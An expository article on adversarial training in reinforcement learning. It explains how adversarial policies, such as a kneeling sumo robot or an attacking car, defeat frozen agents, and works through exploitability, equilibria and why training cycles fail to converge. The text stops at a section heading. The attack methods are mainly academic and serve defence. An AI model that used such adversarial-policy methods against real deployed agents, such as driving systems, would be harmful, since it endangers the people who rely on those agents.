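# Adversarial training in reinforcement learning: defending agents against hostile opponents and perturbed inputs, and what is proved about convergence

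## What are the attacks, and what makes an agent robust?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. When a neural network chooses the actions, the method is called deep reinforcement learning. It has produced programs that play Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft II at or above professional level, as well as controllers for robots and vehicles. These agents can fail badly when someone tries to make them fail. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the trainer builds an attacker, lets it learn, and trains the agent against it. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, trace the idea to robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for the worst disturbance they might face.

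The standard model of a single learning agent is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. The discounted return is the sum of the rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The value function gives the expected return from each starting state under a given policy.

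Suppose a simplified robot sumo wrestler is either standing or fallen. It earns 1 for every step that it begins on its feet, and a fall ends the bout. At each step it can brace or sidestep, and its opponent always shoves. Against a shove, the robot stays upright with probability 0.9 if it braces and 0.5 if it sidesteps. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the value V of always bracing satisfies V = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, which is one point now plus the discounted value of still being upright at the next step. That gives V = 1/0.19, or about 5.26, while always sidestepping gives 1/0.55, or about 1.82. An ordinary learning algorithm would settle on bracing, which is the right choice as long as the opponent keeps shoving.

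A Markov decision process has no room for an opponent that changes its mind: other agents are a fixed part of the environment. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, made this complaint and brought in a model from game theory to replace it. In a Markov game several agents act at the same moment, and their joint action determines the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. The game is zero-sum if it has two players and one player's reward is always minus the other's. Lloyd Shapley had introduced such games in the early 1950s, and his work contains the first proof that a two-player zero-sum game of this kind has a stable pair of policies, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts. (Littman's own motive, he recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*,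 was a video game called "sumo".)

The opponent can now pull as well as shove. Against a pull the odds reverse, so bracing keeps the robot up with probability 0.5 and sidestepping with probability 0.9. The policy "always brace" is still worth 5.26 against an opponent that only shoves, but it is worth 1.82 against one that has noticed the policy and always pulls.

### Where an attacker can act

A realistic wrestler has joints, motors and a network that takes dozens of numbers as input at every step, so an attacker can attack it in several ways. The victim is the wrestler under attack.

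The attacker may falsify the victim's observations. The victim's network receives the positions of its own joints and the opponent's, and the attacker changes those numbers before they reach it, so that the opponent appears to stand half a metre to the left of its true position. This doesn't move anything in the ring, so, as Schott and colleagues point out, a false reading affects the rest of the bout only if it changes what the victim does. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) gave an early demonstration on four Atari games. Policies from all three learning algorithms tested were vulnerable, though one algorithm's policies seemed more vulnerable than the others', and perturbations crafted against one policy also disrupted other policies trained for the same game.

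The attacker may alter the agent's actions instead of its observations. For example, the network outputs a certain torque for the knee, but the motor delivers less.

The attacker may also disturb the forces and dynamics of the environment, by tugging at the wrestler's ankle mid-step or making the floor slippery. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained a second network to push on chosen points of a simulated robot's body, such as both feet of a two-legged walker. They mainly wanted robots trained in simulation to work in the real world, rather than to withstand malicious attackers. They reasoned that a modelling error, such as a floor with more friction than expected, acts on the robot like an extra force.

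Finally, the attacker may control another agent, here the opposing wrestler. It can move its own body but cannot alter the victim's sensors, motors or physics, so the victim sees what is really there. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) introduced the term adversarial policy for a policy trained to attack this way, and found that it can beat a strong victim without being very good at the game.

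The access an attacker needs varies widely across these cases. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a trader can send orders to an exchange but cannot edit other traders' orders. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and calls it "highly impractical" to assume that an attacker can overwrite a victim's observations or rewards. That seems too strong as a general claim, since altered road signs have fooled cars' vision systems without anyone breaking into the car. Still, the difficulty of getting such access is a reason to treat attacks through another agent's behaviour separately.

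Other researchers classify attacks differently. Schott and colleagues count tampering with actions as a change in the dynamics, since in both cases the victim's choices stop having their usual effects. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five targets: environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. An agent uses rewards only while it is learning, so corrupting them is an attack on its training. The defences discussed here do not address reward corruption.

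### Why every case is a zero-sum game

Each of these attacks can be modeled as a Markov game in which the attacker is a player whose moves are the changes it can make. When the attacker falsifies observations, the environment first produces a true reading, the attacker picks a false one, the victim acts on the false one, and the state changes. When the attacker applies forces, both players see the state, the victim chooses torques while the attacker chooses pushes, and the physics combines them. Pinto and colleagues give the victim a reward of r and the attacker −r at every step of this game, which makes it zero-sum.

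An attacker may also act through another agent, even one that was on the victim's side. Suppose the second robot is a training partner whose job is to steady the wrestler, and both learned from the same reward. If somebody hijacks the partner, its old reward no longer affects what it does. It now serves only the hijacker's aim, which is to lower the wrestler's return. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats the contest as zero-sum "regardless of the initial relationship between the two agents". It also covers a hijacker that controls the partner only some of the time.

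This assumes that the attacker's only goal is to hurt the victim. Real attackers may have other goals, such as making money or staying unnoticed, but the assumption is safe for the defender. A policy that secures a certain return against an attacker trying to minimise it secures at least that much against any attacker with the same powers and a different goal. However, the policy may be too cautious and give up reward to guard against an attack that no one would bother to make.

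Researchers must also decide how much power to give the attacker. Pinto and colleagues observe that a strong enough attacker can always stop the victim from doing its task, which leaves the victim nothing to learn. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from severe interference on open ground, but the same interference on the bridge makes crossing virtually impossible however long the agent trains. The agent should learn to take another route if one exists; otherwise, training fails unless the attacker is weaker on the bridge. The agent also learns nothing from attacks that are too mild. "Robust" therefore always means robust to a stated set of attackers, and two results about "the most robust policy" may be about quite different policies.

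### Best response, exploitability and equilibrium

V(π, α) is the victim's expected return when the victim follows policy π and the attacker follows policy α. A best response is a policy that does best against a fixed opponent, so the attacker's best response is an α that minimizes V(π, α) for a fixed π. Finding one is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, because a fixed victim is part of the environment. Gleave and colleagues find their adversarial policies this way, observing the victim's behavior but having no other access to its network.

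Exploitability measures how the victim fares against a best response. The definition in Liu and colleagues, leaving aside partial control, is

Expl(π) = −min over α of V(π, α).

Because of the minus sign, lower exploitability means a more robust policy. The most robust policy is therefore the victim policy π that maximizes the minimum of V(π, α) over all attackers α. Game theorists often measure exploitability as the distance from the best achievable worst case instead, which shifts every number by the same constant.

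| Victim's policy | Value against shoving | Value against pulling | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always brace | 5.26 | 1.82 | −1.82 |
| Always sidestep | 1.82 | 5.26 | −1.82 |
| Choose either at random, half the time each | 2.70 | 2.70 | −2.70 |

Choosing between the two moves with equal probability keeps the robot upright with probability 0.7 whatever the opponent does, so its value is 1/(1 − 0.63), or 2.70. Any other mixture favours one move and does worse against the attack that works best against that move. The most robust policy is therefore random, as it was in Littman's demonstration game. However, it does much worse than bracing against an opponent who only shoves.

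A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies (π\*, α\*) in which each is a best response to the other, so neither side gains by changing alone. The victim's half of such a pair is always a most robust policy. For any other victim policy π,

min over α of V(π, α) ≤ V(π, α\*) ≤ V(π\*, α\*) = min over α of V(π\*, α).

The first step holds because a minimum over attackers cannot exceed the value at any one attacker, the second because π\* is a best response to α\*, and the last because α\* is a best response to π\*. Together, the steps show that no π has a better worst case than π\*. Liu and colleagues prove the same result for their hijacking game.

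The converse is false, since a policy can be as robust as possible without forming an equilibrium with an attacker that best responds to it. Suppose the randomising wrestler faces an attacker that always pulls. The wrestler's policy is as robust as any can be, and pulling is a best response to it because every attack does equally well. But the pair is not an equilibrium, because the wrestler would gain by switching to sidestepping, for a payoff of 5.26. An equilibrium also requires an attacker that the victim cannot exploit. A defender doesn't need one, because the attacker is discarded after training.

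### The training loop

In its generic form, which Schott and colleagues set out as a template, adversarial training goes like this:

1. Start with a victim, often one already trained without any attacker, and an attacker trained against it.
2. Freeze the attacker and update the victim some number of times on the bouts they play.
3. Freeze the victim and update the attacker some number of times.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until some stopping rule applies, then keep the victim.

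The attacker and victim learn more or less simultaneously if each makes one small update per round, but with very many updates each, they take turns playing something close to a best response. Schott and colleagues report that practitioners usually give the attacker more updates than the victim. They warn that training becomes unstable if the attacker changes too fast, and that a victim that trains too long against one frozen attacker forgets how to handle earlier ones.

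Retraining and self-play are easy to confuse with this loop. Retraining skips step 3, so the victim learns to beat a single known attacker. Gleave and colleagues found that this protected the victim against that attacker, but running the attack again produced a new one that worked. Self-play has no dedicated attacker. The agent trains against current or past copies of itself. The wrestlers that Gleave and colleagues attacked had learned this way, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. Those copies resemble one another and try to win in the normal way, so a weakness that none of them probes can survive hundreds of millions of training steps.

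### Three promises that are easy to mix up

The training loop is not inherently guaranteed to converge. A convergence guarantee is a theorem that, under stated assumptions, the victim's exploitability will be within some small δ of the lowest possible after a given number of updates. The theorem doesn't establish how well the resulting agent will perform. Even the best possible worst-case performance may be poor, as it would be for an agent that has to cross the narrow bridge.

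A certificate is a proved bound on how one finished policy behaves under attack, for instance that its return stays above some number as long as no sensor reading is off by more than a set amount. A policy can have a certificate however it was trained, even if it is far from the most robust policy possible. Liu and colleagues describe two main ways of getting certificates. One bounds the network's outputs over a range of inputs. The other, randomised smoothing, adds noise to the observations and bounds how far an attacker could then shift the outcome. Both mostly cover tampering with the victim's inputs, so they help little against an opponent who simply behaves strangely.

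Most published evidence is weaker, showing only that the policy did well against the attackers it was tested against. Liu and colleagues also rely on this kind of evidence outside the small games where they can compute an exact best response. For their simulated sumo robots, they use a standard learning algorithm to train a new attacker against each fully trained victim, then report how often the attacker wins. A low win rate may mean that the victim is robust or that the attacker is weak.

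The three fit together in a simple way. For a given victim and a given set of permitted attacks,

certified return ≤ true worst-case return ≤ lowest return seen in testing.

A certificate gives a lower bound on an agent's true worst case, and testing gives an upper bound. A convergence guarantee limits how far that worst case can fall below the best worst case any policy could achieve. Testing the always-bracing wrestler only against shovers would give 5.26, but its true worst case is 1.82. Training that had converged would have produced a wrestler with a worst case of 2.70.

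## How can an opponent defeat a trained agent just by how it behaves?

The wrestler that always braces has a worst case of 1.82, but finding this requires considering an opponent that pulls. With two moves on each side, a short calculation finds the worst opponent. A simulated humanoid receives dozens of numbers at every step and may meet an opponent in any posture that the opponent's joints allow, so nobody can check every possible opponent. An attacker can instead search for a damaging opponent by training one.

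### Freezing the victim

Gleave and colleagues set up the search like this:

1. Take a finished victim and hold its policy fixed.
2. Take control of the other agent, starting from an untrained network.
3. Play the two against each other, and reward the attacker when the victim loses.
4. Update only the attacker, with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, until it stops improving.

Step 1 turns a two-player problem into a one-player problem. In a Markov game, the probability T(s′ | s, a, b) of moving from state s to state s′ depends on the attacker's action a and the victim's action b. If the victim's policy π never changes, b can be averaged out:

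T\_α(s′ | s, a) = Σ\_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b).

The attacker does not know π, so it cannot write these probabilities down, but it can sample from them by playing. Against the wrestler that always braces, it would soon learn to pull.

The reduction to one player works only if the victim stays fixed, because the probabilities above would keep changing if the victim learned during the attack. Real victims often are fixed. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems validate a model and then freeze it so that further training cannot introduce new faults. *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) considers an online game whose developer can retrain the computer player, but only after collecting a large number of matches.

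The attacker must play against the victim, or a copy of it, for millions of steps, but it does not need the victim's weights, its internal activations or the ability to alter its sensor inputs. That much practice is easy for someone who can download the model but hard for someone who meets it once on the road. Training against a similar agent may help. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, found that attacks transfer to some extent between victims that differ only in training settings and starting conditions. Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman (2022), in *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that an attacker learned faster and ended up stronger when it could read the victim's internal state at every step.

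### The simulated robot games

Gleave and colleagues attacked publicly released players of four games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. The other two are sumo bouts, one between humanoids and one between four-legged "ants". The victims had trained by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, 1.5% to 2.9% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. The attackers learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method that keeps each change to the policy small, and received a reward only at the end of a game.

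In You Shall Not Pass, the attacking blocker won 86% of its games without ever standing up, while the normal blocker won 47%. The attacker dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The attacker in Kick and Defend never stood up either. In humanoid sumo, where falling loses the bout, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One of the three victims fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. The kneeling attacker won 62% and 45% of bouts against the other two, less than normal opponents did, and the attack did poorly against the ants.

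The 86% win rate came from the best of five attackers. When Wu and colleagues repeated the attack from eight random starts, the average win rate in the same game was just above 50%, barely better than the normal blocker's. They attributed the difference to the starting conditions. A real attacker can train five policies and use the best, so 86% is the better guide to the danger. A tester who trains only one attacker could see it win half its games and conclude that the runner has no special weakness.

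### Confusion or obstruction?

A blocker lying on the floor might win simply because it is in the way, or because the victim has never seen such strange behavior. Gleave and colleagues tested both explanations and found that strangeness alone was not enough in most of the games. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp were also strange, yet they won less than 1% of matches in You Shall Not Pass and sumo. They did win 30% to 50% in Kick and Defend.

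To test for obstruction, the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner. They replaced it in the runner's input with a fixed, typical starting position and changed nothing else.

| | Games won by the normal blocker | Games won by the attacking blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Runner sees its opponent | 47% | 86% |
| Runner is blinded | 78% | 1% at most |

With its policy unchanged, the attacker almost never beats a runner that cannot see it, so it must have been winning through what the runner saw. An ideal reasoner never does worse with more information, but this network had learned to use its opponent's position in ways that helped against ordinary blockers and failed badly against this one. The network's internal activations fit this explanation. Under a statistical model of normal play, the activations caused by the attacker were even less likely than those caused by random flailing.

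The table also shows that these players cannot be ranked from best to worst, because the attacker beats the runner, the blinded runner beats the attacker, and the normal blocker beats the blinded runner. This is a problem for self-play, which works best when a player that beats its predecessors is also better in general. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a similar case in Go, where adversarial policies win over 97% of their games against the program KataGo, but amateurs easily defeat them.

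Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim becomes easier to attack as its opponent controls more of its input, as other researchers had concluded about image classifiers. The humanoid's joint positions take up 24 numbers in the victim's observation and the ant's take up 15, and the attack worked much better against humanoids. This supports the idea only weakly, because it is a single comparison between two bodies that differ in more than their number of joints. The ant has four legs, so it is presumably harder to topple however its opponent behaves.

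### Why limiting the perturbation does not help

Defences against falsified observations usually assume that the false reading ô differs from the true reading o by at most ε. The trainer can then try to make the victim act similarly on any two readings within ε of each other.

An opponent can attack through its behaviour by changing the true state, while the victim's readings stay correct. The perturbation is then zero (ô = o), which is within any limit ε, including ε = 0. For example, the rules allow a blocker to curl up on the floor, a posture far from those the runner met in training. A guarantee about readings within ε of the true state doesn't bound what happens when that state is unfamiliar.

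If the trainer made ε large enough to cover every posture an opponent could adopt, the runner would have to act in much the same way whatever its opponent did. It would then be in roughly the same position as the blinded runner, which lost 78% of its games to a normal blocker. The defence has to remove the victim's bad responses to its opponent while preserving its ability to respond, and the distance between readings does not distinguish bad responses from useful ones.

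### Stronger attackers

The original attack rewards winning and leaves the algorithm to discover how. Wu and colleagues pointed it towards the victim's decisions. Their attacker maximises the usual PPO objective plus an extra term,

λ · (‖â − a‖ − ‖ô − o‖).

Here o and a are the victim's next observation and action in a recorded game, while ô and â are the ones predicted if the attacker moves differently. (ô is another true observation, not a false reading.) The term favours moves that change the victim's action a lot but its observation only a little. The attacker can still make bigger changes to the observation whenever they win more games, so this preference is not a perturbation limit.

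Computing the term requires two extra networks, one that predicts the victim's next observation and one that imitates its policy, so the attacker must see the victim's observations and actions but still doesn't need its weights. The weight λ changes from step to step and is larger when the imitation network's output depends heavily on the opponent's position. In You Shall Not Pass, the average win rate rose from about 50% to 60%, and the attacker reached 50% after 11 million steps instead of 20 million. In a simulated game of Pong, the average win rate rose from 90% to 100%. Most of the benefit seems to come from raising λ at the right steps. With a constant λ the attacker did no better than the original, and with λ set from random importance scores its win rate fell to about 40%.

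Guo and colleagues trained the attacker to maximise V\_α − V\_ν, its own expected return minus the victim's, because maximising its own return alone hurts the victim as much as possible only in a zero-sum game. Many games are not zero-sum, for instance because they penalise both players for a draw. In a zero-sum game V\_ν = −V\_α, so the difference is 2V\_α and the attack is equivalent to maximising V\_α alone. In other games the attacker needs to know the victim's reward at each step, which Guo and colleagues think is usually visible from the score, the units killed or the resources collected.

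The change mattered most in the strategy game StarCraft II, where players earn many intermediate rewards that have little to do with how their opponent is doing. The new attacker won 98% of its games there, compared with 31% for the original method. In ant sumo, a player that leaves the ring without touching its opponent gets a draw, and the new attacker learned to exploit this rule. By jumping out, it avoided losing in about 88% of bouts. Blinding the victim made almost no difference, because this exploit has little to do with confusing the victim.

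Blinding the victim helped in StarCraft II, but far less than in You Shall Not Pass or Kick and Defend. Against the new attacker, the victim avoided defeat in 2% of games normally and 24% when blinded. The blinded victim avoided defeat in 98% of games against the original attack, so blinding alone did not leave it unable to play. The new attacker was probably outplaying the victim as well as confusing it.

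In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2025), Jiang, Tian and colleagues used OpenAI's 2024 language model GPT-4o to write reward functions as code. In each round GPT-4o proposed four reward functions, the researchers briefly trained an attacker on each, and GPT-4o used the training records to pick the best one as the basis for the next round. Four rounds were enough to produce the final reward. For humanoid sumo, this reward scored the attacker on keeping its balance, destabilising its opponent and controlling the ring, and shifted the emphasis from balance to aggression as the win rate rose.

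The method then trains a separate network to find critical states, the moments when replacing the victim's action with a random one does the most damage. In humanoid sumo, random actions at these moments raised the victim's failure rate from 65% to 88%, while the same number at randomly chosen moments raised it only to 68%. In the last stage of training, the attacker earns a bonus, similar to Wu and colleagues' extra term, for changing the victim's action in critical states. Jiang and colleagues compared the results with their own runs of the 2019 and 2021 methods in three of the robot games and three simulated driving tasks.

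| Task | Win/loss reward (2019) | Difference in returns (2021) | Reward written by GPT-4o | The same, plus critical states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid sumo | 37% | 51% | 60% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 80% | 87% | 91% |
| Highway merge | 33% | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Highway exit | 28% | 41% | 51% | 55% |
| Highway cut-in | 27% | 33% | 51% | 54% |

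The written rewards account for most of the gain over the 2021 method, especially in driving. Critical states add another three to seven points and improve the older attacks by similar amounts. The attacker has more access than the label "black-box" suggests, since it sees everything the victim observes and learns to imitate the victim's actions. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* relaxes a different requirement by using bystanders that take no part in the victim's task.

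### Traffic and teammates

Driving is less clear-cut than sumo, because other drivers are not normally trying to make anyone crash. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasan, Paras and Bera (2025) gave an attacking car 1 point if only the victim crashed, 0.5 if both did and −1 if only the attacker did. The victim's reward fell, but they report no crash rates. This scoring discourages the attacker from crashing alone, but it does not ensure that the victim could have escaped. Gleave and colleagues had avoided driving because even the best possible driver may be unable to avoid a car that is trying to hit it. The driving figures in the table above therefore mix mistakes that training could correct with crashes that perhaps no policy could prevent.

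The problem is worse when the agents share a goal. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes a small cooperative game in which one of the partner's actions gives both players −1 whatever the victim does. An attacker trained in the usual way always picks that action, and the victim learns nothing from it. The paper therefore allows only rational attackers, meaning those whose policy would be a best response to some possible teammate. The attacker then has to find a rational policy with which the victim coordinates badly. In the small game, the victim responds by choosing its two actions with equal probability, which guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.5 with any rational partner.

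That restriction suits a robot that will work with unfamiliar but well-meaning partners, but not one whose partner might be hijacked, since a hijacker could sabotage the task. Recent attacks on teams also differ in the control they assume. According to *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the AMI attack needs direct control of a malicious agent, while the Wolfpack attack needs access to the teammates that come to the aid of the agent it attacked first.

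### The attack as a measurement

Training an attacker against a frozen victim also gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. Gleave and colleagues could conclude from the attackers' win rates that the victims and their self-play partners were not in a Nash equilibrium, because in an equilibrium no new opponent could do better against the victim than the old one.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) uses the same test to track the training of Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker by self-play. Attackers trained against an early version of Solly, taken after 10,000 training steps, earned an average reward of about 1.0 per round, and later versions were progressively harder to exploit. Self-play apparently made Solly more robust, but the attackers used small networks, and stronger attackers might have found more weaknesses.

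*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a set of two-player training methods by freezing each finished policy and training a PPO attacker against it until the attacker stopped improving. The attackers eventually won more than half their games against every policy, and over 90% against agents trained with independent PPO, in which each player learns as if the other were part of the environment.

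## Why can training against an attacker fail to converge?

The simplest defence is to retrain the agent against a known attacker. Gleave and colleagues tried two versions of this on the runner in You Shall Not Pass. In the first, the runner faced only the attacking blocker. In the second, it faced either the attacking blocker or the normal one, chosen at random for each game. Both versions cut the attacker's win rate from more than 85% to around 10%.

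When the researchers repeated the attack on each retrained runner, the new attackers won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. They won differently, though, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner up. Gleave and colleagues found this mildly encouraging, since confusing the runner was no longer enough, and they suggested training against a growing pool of attackers. (Other researchers later tried repeated rounds of attack and defence in Go.)

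Retraining against only the attacker also made the runner lose its ability to play against the normal blocker. A runner retrained against both opponents did better, but it still lost 57% of its games to the normal blocker, up from just under half before retraining.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting to one opponent. If the trainer retrains the always-bracing wrestler against an opponent that pulls, the wrestler switches to always sidestepping. Its exploitability is still −1.82, because an opponent that shoves can now exploit it just as much as the puller could before.

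Adding the old opponent to the training pool does not help here. If half the bouts are against a shover and half against a puller, always bracing has an average return of (5.26 + 1.82)/2 = 3.54, and so does always sidestepping. The most robust policy, which picks a move at random at each step, averages only 2.70. Because a learner that maximises its average return against this pool moves away from the most robust policy, the attacker has to change as the victim changes.

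### Rock-paper-scissors

Letting both sides learn brings a different problem, which Liu and colleagues illustrate with rock-paper-scissors. This is a zero-sum Markov game with one state and one step. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a tie is worth 0. If the victim plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities x = (x\_R, x\_P, x\_S) and the attacker with probabilities y, the victim's expected payoff is

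V(x, y) = x\_R(y\_S − y\_P) + x\_P(y\_R − y\_S) + x\_S(y\_P − y\_R).

The equal mix (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) earns 0 on average against any opponent, so its exploitability is 0, the lowest possible. A victim that always plays the same move has an exploitability of 1.

Suppose the players take turns computing a best response. The victim starts with rock, so the attacker learns paper. The victim then learns scissors, the attacker rock, the victim paper, the attacker scissors, and the victim is back at rock. The victim's exploitability stays at 1 throughout, even though each round of training takes it from losing every game to winning every game. If the players compute their best responses at the same time, they can move together from rock to paper to scissors, with the same result.

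Gradient training takes smaller steps, which seems a natural remedy. Each player shifts its probabilities slightly towards the moves that do well against the other's current mix. With step size h, the victim adds h(y\_S − y\_P) to its probability of rock and updates its other moves in the same way. The attacker follows the same rule with x in place of y, because the game is symmetric.

Suppose the step size is h = 0.1, the victim plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), and the attacker plays the equal mix. The victim stays put, since every move does equally well against the equal mix. The attacker shifts toward paper, to about (0.333, 0.343, 0.323), because the victim plays rock too often. After this step, the attacker has moved away from the equal mix and the victim is no closer to it.

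The same thing happens from any other starting point. Let u and v be the victim's and attacker's deviations from the equal mix, and let P be the payoff matrix, so that V = xᵀPy. The updates are

u′ = u + hPv and v′ = v + hPu.

Squaring the lengths and adding them gives

|u′|² + |v′|² = |u|² + |v|² + 2h(uᵀPv + vᵀPu) + h²(|Pu|² + |Pv|²).

The middle term is zero because one player's gain is the other's loss (Pᵀ = −P). The entries of each deviation sum to zero, so |Pu|² = 3|u|², and likewise for v. The expression therefore equals (1 + 3h²)(|u|² + |v|²), so the players' combined distance from the equal mix grows by a factor of √(1 + 3h²) at every step.

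At h = 0.1, the distance grows by about 1.5% per step, so it doubles in 47 steps. From the starting point above, one of the probabilities reaches zero after about 120 steps. The formula then stops applying, because the trainer has to project the result back to a valid set of probabilities. A smaller h slows the outward spiral but doesn't reverse it.

If the players take turns, so that the victim responds to the attacker's new mix instead of its old one, the drift disappears but the cycling continues. |u|² + |v|² + h·vᵀPu then stays exactly constant as long as all the probabilities are positive. At h = 0.1, this keeps the players' combined distance from the equal mix within a band about 9% wide, so they circle it indefinitely.

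Now let only the victim take small steps, while the attacker plays a best response every time. Against (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) the attacker plays paper. The victim responds by moving h of probability from rock, which loses to paper, to scissors, which beats it. The victim's squared distance from the equal mix becomes

|u′|² = |u|² − 2h·Expl(x) + 2h².

The last term is the squared length of the step. The middle term appears because the attacker's best response wins exactly Expl(x) from the victim on average. So the victim moves closer to the equal mix whenever its exploitability is above h, and its exploitability eventually stays at or below about 2h, though the victim may keep moving. With h = 0.1, the victim in this example cycles through (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), each with an exploitability of 0.1. A smaller h gives a smaller cycle.

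The result depends on which player is slow. If the attacker took the small steps and the victim best-responded, the attacker would approach the equal mix, but the victim would keep jumping from one move to another and its exploitability would stay at 1.

Liu and colleagues ran five schemes on this game and tracked the victim's exploitability:

| Scheme | Attacker | Victim | Did the victim reach low exploitability? |
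|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous gradient | Small step | Small step | No |
| Alternating gradient | Small step | Small step, after the attacker's | No |
| Simultaneous best response | Best response | Best response | No |
| Alternating best response | Best response | Best response, after the attacker's | No |
| Gradient against a best response | Best response | Small step, after the attacker's | Yes, close to 0 |

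The calculation above covers only rock-paper-scissors. We need a separate proof to show that combining a slow-learning victim with a fast-learning attacker also works in games with many states.

### Why averaging is not enough

Rock-paper-scissors has a simpler fix, which is to average the victim's strategy over training. A victim that cycles through rock, scissors and paper spends a third of its time on each, so its average is the equal mix. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, note that averaging also works for gradient training in matrix games, the one-step games whose payoffs fit in a table. They warn that the argument depends on convexity, which multi-step games lack.

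The argument has two parts. First, gradient steps do well on average over training, which requires the victim's payoff to be concave in its own policy and the attacker's loss to be convex in its own policy. Second, a good average over many policies can be turned into one good policy. In a matrix game, V is linear in x, so the averaged mix earns exactly the average of what the separate mixes earned, whatever the attacker does.

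Both parts can fail when a game lasts for several steps. A wrestler that braces with probability p against a shover has value 1/(0.55 − 0.36p). This function is convex in p, but the player trying to maximise it needs a concave one. The values of always bracing and always sidestepping against the shover average 3.54, as before, but a wrestler that braces with probability 1/2 gets only 2.70. By symmetry, this averaged policy is still the most robust one here.

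A small guessing game shows how averaging can produce a bad policy. At each step the victim picks left or right and the attacker guesses which. The victim gets 1 if the guess is wrong and −1 if it is correct. The game ends if the victim picks left, but ends with probability only 0.1 if the victim picks right, so a victim that always picks right plays for ten steps on average.

| Victim's policy | Attacker always guesses left | Attacker always guesses right |
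|---|---|---|
| Always left | −1 | +1 |
| Always right | +10 | −10 |
| Equal mix at each step | 0 | 0 |
| Left with probability 10/11 at each step | −0.89 | +0.89 |

Suppose that during training the victim's policy was "always left" in ten of every eleven rounds and "always right" in the other one. Its average payoff is 0 against either guess, as good as the equal mix, because games in the "always right" round lasted ten times as long and so balanced the other ten rounds. But averaging the action probabilities gives the policy in the last row, which has an exploitability of 0.89 because it rarely plays right for long.

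The trainer could instead keep all the old policies and draw one at random for each game. This earns 0 against an attacker that always makes the same guess, but an attacker with a memory can guess left first and, if the game continues, guess right from then on. The victim then loses 18/11, or about 1.64, per game. Drawing old policies at random also doesn't fix the first part of the argument, because the training run may not have done well on average.

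This is a multi-step game with a single state. Its value is the expected reward per step divided by the probability of stopping at each step. John von Neumann studied such "ratio games" in 1945, and Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich use them to show that familiar proof methods can fail even in a simple environment.

### Condon's result

Anne Condon had found a similar pattern in 1990 in simple stochastic games, where only one player can act in each state and the only rewards are in certain final states. According to Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich's account of her results, learning can cycle without approaching an equilibrium if both players compute best responses. It can also cycle if both use policy iteration, in which a player works out the value of each action against the opponent's current policy and switches to better actions. This happens even when the players know those values exactly,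 so noisy data does not cause the cycling. The process converges if one player uses policy iteration and the other computes a best response each time.

The scheme that converges resembles the Hoffman–Karp algorithm, which *Finding Optimal Strategies of Almost Acyclic Simple Stochastic Games* (2014) describes. The minimising player computes a best response, the maximising player switches to better actions, and they repeat. The best response gives the worst-case value of the maximising player's policy in each state, and each switch raises that value in some states without lowering it in any other. The maximising player therefore never returns to an earlier policy, and because it has only finitely many deterministic policies, the process must stop. When both players use policy iteration, an improvement against the opponent's current policy may vanish when the opponent changes.

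The 2014 paper proves that the number of rounds grows at most linearly with the size of the game if each of the maximising player's states has at most one exit that lies on a cycle. A deterministic policy is enough in these games because the players never move at the same time. But in rock-paper-scissors, where players move simultaneously, a victim that jumps to the best action would cycle even against a best-responding attacker, so it has to take small steps.

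### How hard is the general problem?

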